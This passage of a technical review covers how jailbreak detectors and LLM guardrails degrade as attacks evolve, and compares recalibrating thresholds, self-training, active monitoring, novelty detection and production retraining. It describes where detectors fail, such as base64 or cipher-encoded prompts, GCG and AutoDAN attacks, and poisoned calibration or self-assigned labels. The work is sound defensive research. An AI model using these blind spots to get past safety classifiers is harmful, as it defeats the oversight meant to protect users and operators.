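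The same study tested new thresholds on the original task of separating harmful from benign prompts. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, and a threshold chosen on labelled examples from that set raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.664. When the researchers encoded both harmful and benign prompts in base64 or a simple cipher, AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, so only a different score could help.

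### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat and 3,900 jailbreaks, about 900 of which come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The data runs from February to December 2023.

The other 3,000 simulate how jailbreaks spread. JailbreakChat was a website where users voted on reusable jailbreak templates. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates from archived copies of the site, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts. They then inserted a harmful request into each template.

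Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on the first month of data and then left unchanged, missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months, rising from 0.2% to 5.5% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. This drift is slow compared with the sudden losses described earlier, and the dataset probably makes it look slower than it was. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 74 templates, so the same text recurs. The jailbreaks and benign prompts also come from different sources, which makes them easier to tell apart, as Fomin's tests on left-out datasets showed.

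### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every new prompt would be too expensive, so Piet and colleagues used self-training:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector classifies the next week's prompts.
3. The developer adds those prompts to the training data and treats the detector's verdicts as correct labels.
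4. The developer retrains the detector on all the data so far and uses the new version for the following week.

Over the whole period, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Weekly self-training cut this to 0.3%, as did weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt. In the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

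The method works because new jailbreaks in this dataset resemble old ones. The detector still recognises most of them, labels them correctly, and so provides good examples for the next version. It needs an accurate start, as the following recall figures at a 1% false-positive rate show:

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
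| Llama 3B, one week of initial labels, weekly updates | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week of initial labels, monthly updates | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Frozen Llama 3B with a trainable final layer, one month, weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| TinyLlama, one month, weekly | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

In three of the five rows, self-training did worse than no retraining. Retraining on correct labels worked in every row, so label quality limited the results more than model size did. Retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about also failed, with a recall of 97.8%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

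Self-training would also be harder on live traffic, where attacks are rarer. About one prompt in six in the dataset is a jailbreak. With 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, more than 99% of the detector's jailbreak labels are correct. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, only half of those labels would be correct at the same error rates.

Piet and colleagues give no rule for setting the threshold after each update. They report recall at fixed false-positive rates, which they could calculate because they had the true labels. An operator would need a separate set of benign prompts to calibrate each new version. The dataset has only about 450 benign prompts per week, too few to calibrate for a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would mean less than one false alarm among them.

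### Sudden novelty and active monitoring

Self-training fails when a new attack looks nothing like the old ones. The detector scores the attack as benign, and the next round of training uses it as an example of a harmless prompt.

Piet and colleagues tested for this weakness with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that defeats a model's safety training. Neither appears in the dataset. The self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful answer and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. If such attacks reached a live system, most would enter the training data with the wrong label.

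The researchers' second method, active monitoring, starts with prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation service classified as harmful. GPT-4o-mini separates each prompt into a harmful request and the surrounding template. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

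Counting types of harm helps exclude prompts that are harmful but not reusable. For example, a long violent story may lead to ten violent answers regardless of which requests the system inserts, but those answers count as only one type of harm.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, at a 1% false-positive rate. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, but it caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. It needs the model's answer and several extra model calls, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts to label than to blocking attacks in real time.

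When Piet and colleagues applied it to everything the self-trained detector had allowed, overall recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and false positives from 1% to 1.1%. They assumed attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to corrupt the self-assigned labels.

### Treating new attacks as unfamiliar inputs

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that looks for inputs unlike its training data and learns from them immediately. In the paper's preliminary test, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in base64.

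AdaptiveGuard is a small GPT-2 model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how unfamiliar a prompt is by its Mahalanobis distance from the training data,

d(x) = min over c of √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

where f(x) is the prompt's average activation vector in a late layer, μ_c is the mean vector for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the vectors vary around those means. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if d(x) is above the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

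The researchers tested this on 1,050 prompts from ten jailbreak methods and 954 ordinary prompts. The novelty threshold had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, for an F1 of 96.1%. Lowering it to the 90th percentile raised recall to 98.7% but cut precision to 84.4%.

These figures imply that the threshold flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, although it was set to flag only 1% of the training data. One likely reason is that the model had already seen the training prompts, so they lie closer to the class means than new prompts do. The test also had no harmless prompts in unusual formats, such as a question in Zulu, and the guardrail might well flag those too.

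Each unfamiliar prompt triggers a small LoRA update. The guardrail reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), compared with four for Llama Guard. After the updates, its median F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights.

The updates used only prompts that the novelty threshold had correctly identified as jailbreaks. A live system would also flag benign prompts, and retraining on those as if they were unsafe would increase false alarms.

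The 80% is also close to what a classifier would score by flagging everything, if unsafe is the positive class. Of the ordinary prompts, 640 are unsafe and 314 are safe, so that classifier would have an F1 of 80.3%. The fully fine-tuned version scored 80.0% to 80.1% after every attack and caught every held-out jailbreak, which is about what flagging everything would produce. Yang and colleagues do not report false-positive rates after the updates, so it is unclear how many benign prompts the better version blocks.

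### Retraining in production

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which describes how the Chinese technology company Sangfor updates its 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from live traffic. Two of the threats were kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard learned nothing about these two because neither triggered its novelty threshold. Its F1 was 18.8% on one and 70.1% on the other.

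Sangfor's system also has a novelty threshold, but it measures each training example's distance only from the other examples and recalculates the threshold for every new version. It sends unfamiliar prompts to staff once 30 similar ones have accumulated. After staff confirm a new threat, language models generate roughly 4,000 related examples, both harmful and benign. The system keeps all examples that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some that it handles well, and uses them to train a new version.

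Leaving out the easy examples made the retrained classifier worse, as in Piet and colleagues' experiment with uncertain data. For gambling-related requests, leaving them out raised the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Ming and colleagues report recall and false positives for two of the threats. The last column below estimates what a new threshold alone would have achieved, if the original scores followed normal distributions with equal spread:

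| Threat | Original version: recall / false positives | Retrained version: recall / false positives | Original version at the retrained version's false-positive rate: estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% / 17.8% | 98.9% / 1.5% | 8% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% / 66.9% | 97.7% / 1.7% | 27% |

The estimates are rough, but the gap is large. Retraining raised recall and cut false positives for both threats, which no single threshold on the original scores could do.

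The system also achieved F1 scores between 92% and 97% on published attacks that had not contributed training data. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

### A new threshold for every version

A retrained classifier needs a new threshold, even if it ranks inputs better. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of learning from a few observed jailbreaks, fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 and then reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. Matching the refusal rate makes the comparison between the two versions fair, because the new one cannot catch more attacks simply by blocking more prompts.

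The new threshold should be set using benign prompts that were not used for retraining. A classifier tends to give benign prompts it was trained on lower harm scores than new ones, so a threshold based on the training prompts would be too low and would flag more new benign prompts than intended.

### Labels, delay, cost and forgetting

| | New threshold | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Benign prompts, which the operator may already have | Examples of the new attack and similar benign prompts, or an initial detector accurate enough to label them |
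| Delay | One pass over the calibration set | 16 to 24 hours per threat at Sangfor |
| Cost | Scoring 1,000 stored prompts in Shire and Kim's tests | About two hours of staff time and six hours on eight H100 processors at Sangfor |
| Forgetting | None, because the scores stay the same | Possible unless training includes old examples |
| Precision and recall | Usually trades one for the other | Can improve both |

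Before Sangfor automated the process, retraining for one threat took 40 to 90 hours. An AdaptiveGuard update takes 0.6 seconds, but this figure excludes the work of confirming that a prompt is an attack.

To limit forgetting, Sangfor starts each version from the same base model and trains it on the examples kept from every earlier round. It releases the new version only if F1 reaches 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any older one. After six rounds, F1 on six general safety benchmarks was at most 0.3 points lower than at the start. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing.

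Bad data can undermine both retraining and moving the threshold. Shire and Kim show that a few harmful prompts in a calibration set can ruin a threshold, and they note that other researchers have already poisoned the update process of a jailbreak classifier. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly for this reason.

An operator can combine retraining with a threshold change, lowering the threshold as soon as a new attack appears and restoring the normal false-positive rate once a retrained classifier is ready. Lowering the threshold helps only if the attacks score high enough to be caught at a tolerable false-positive rate.

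Some operators see too few failures to justify retraining. For them, *LiSA* (2026) proposes keeping the guardrail fixed and turning occasional user reports into reusable rules. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores past attacks in a memory that the guardrail consults. Such memories tend to make a guardrail block harmless requests that resemble a stored attack, so each entry also describes a similar request that the guardrail should allow.
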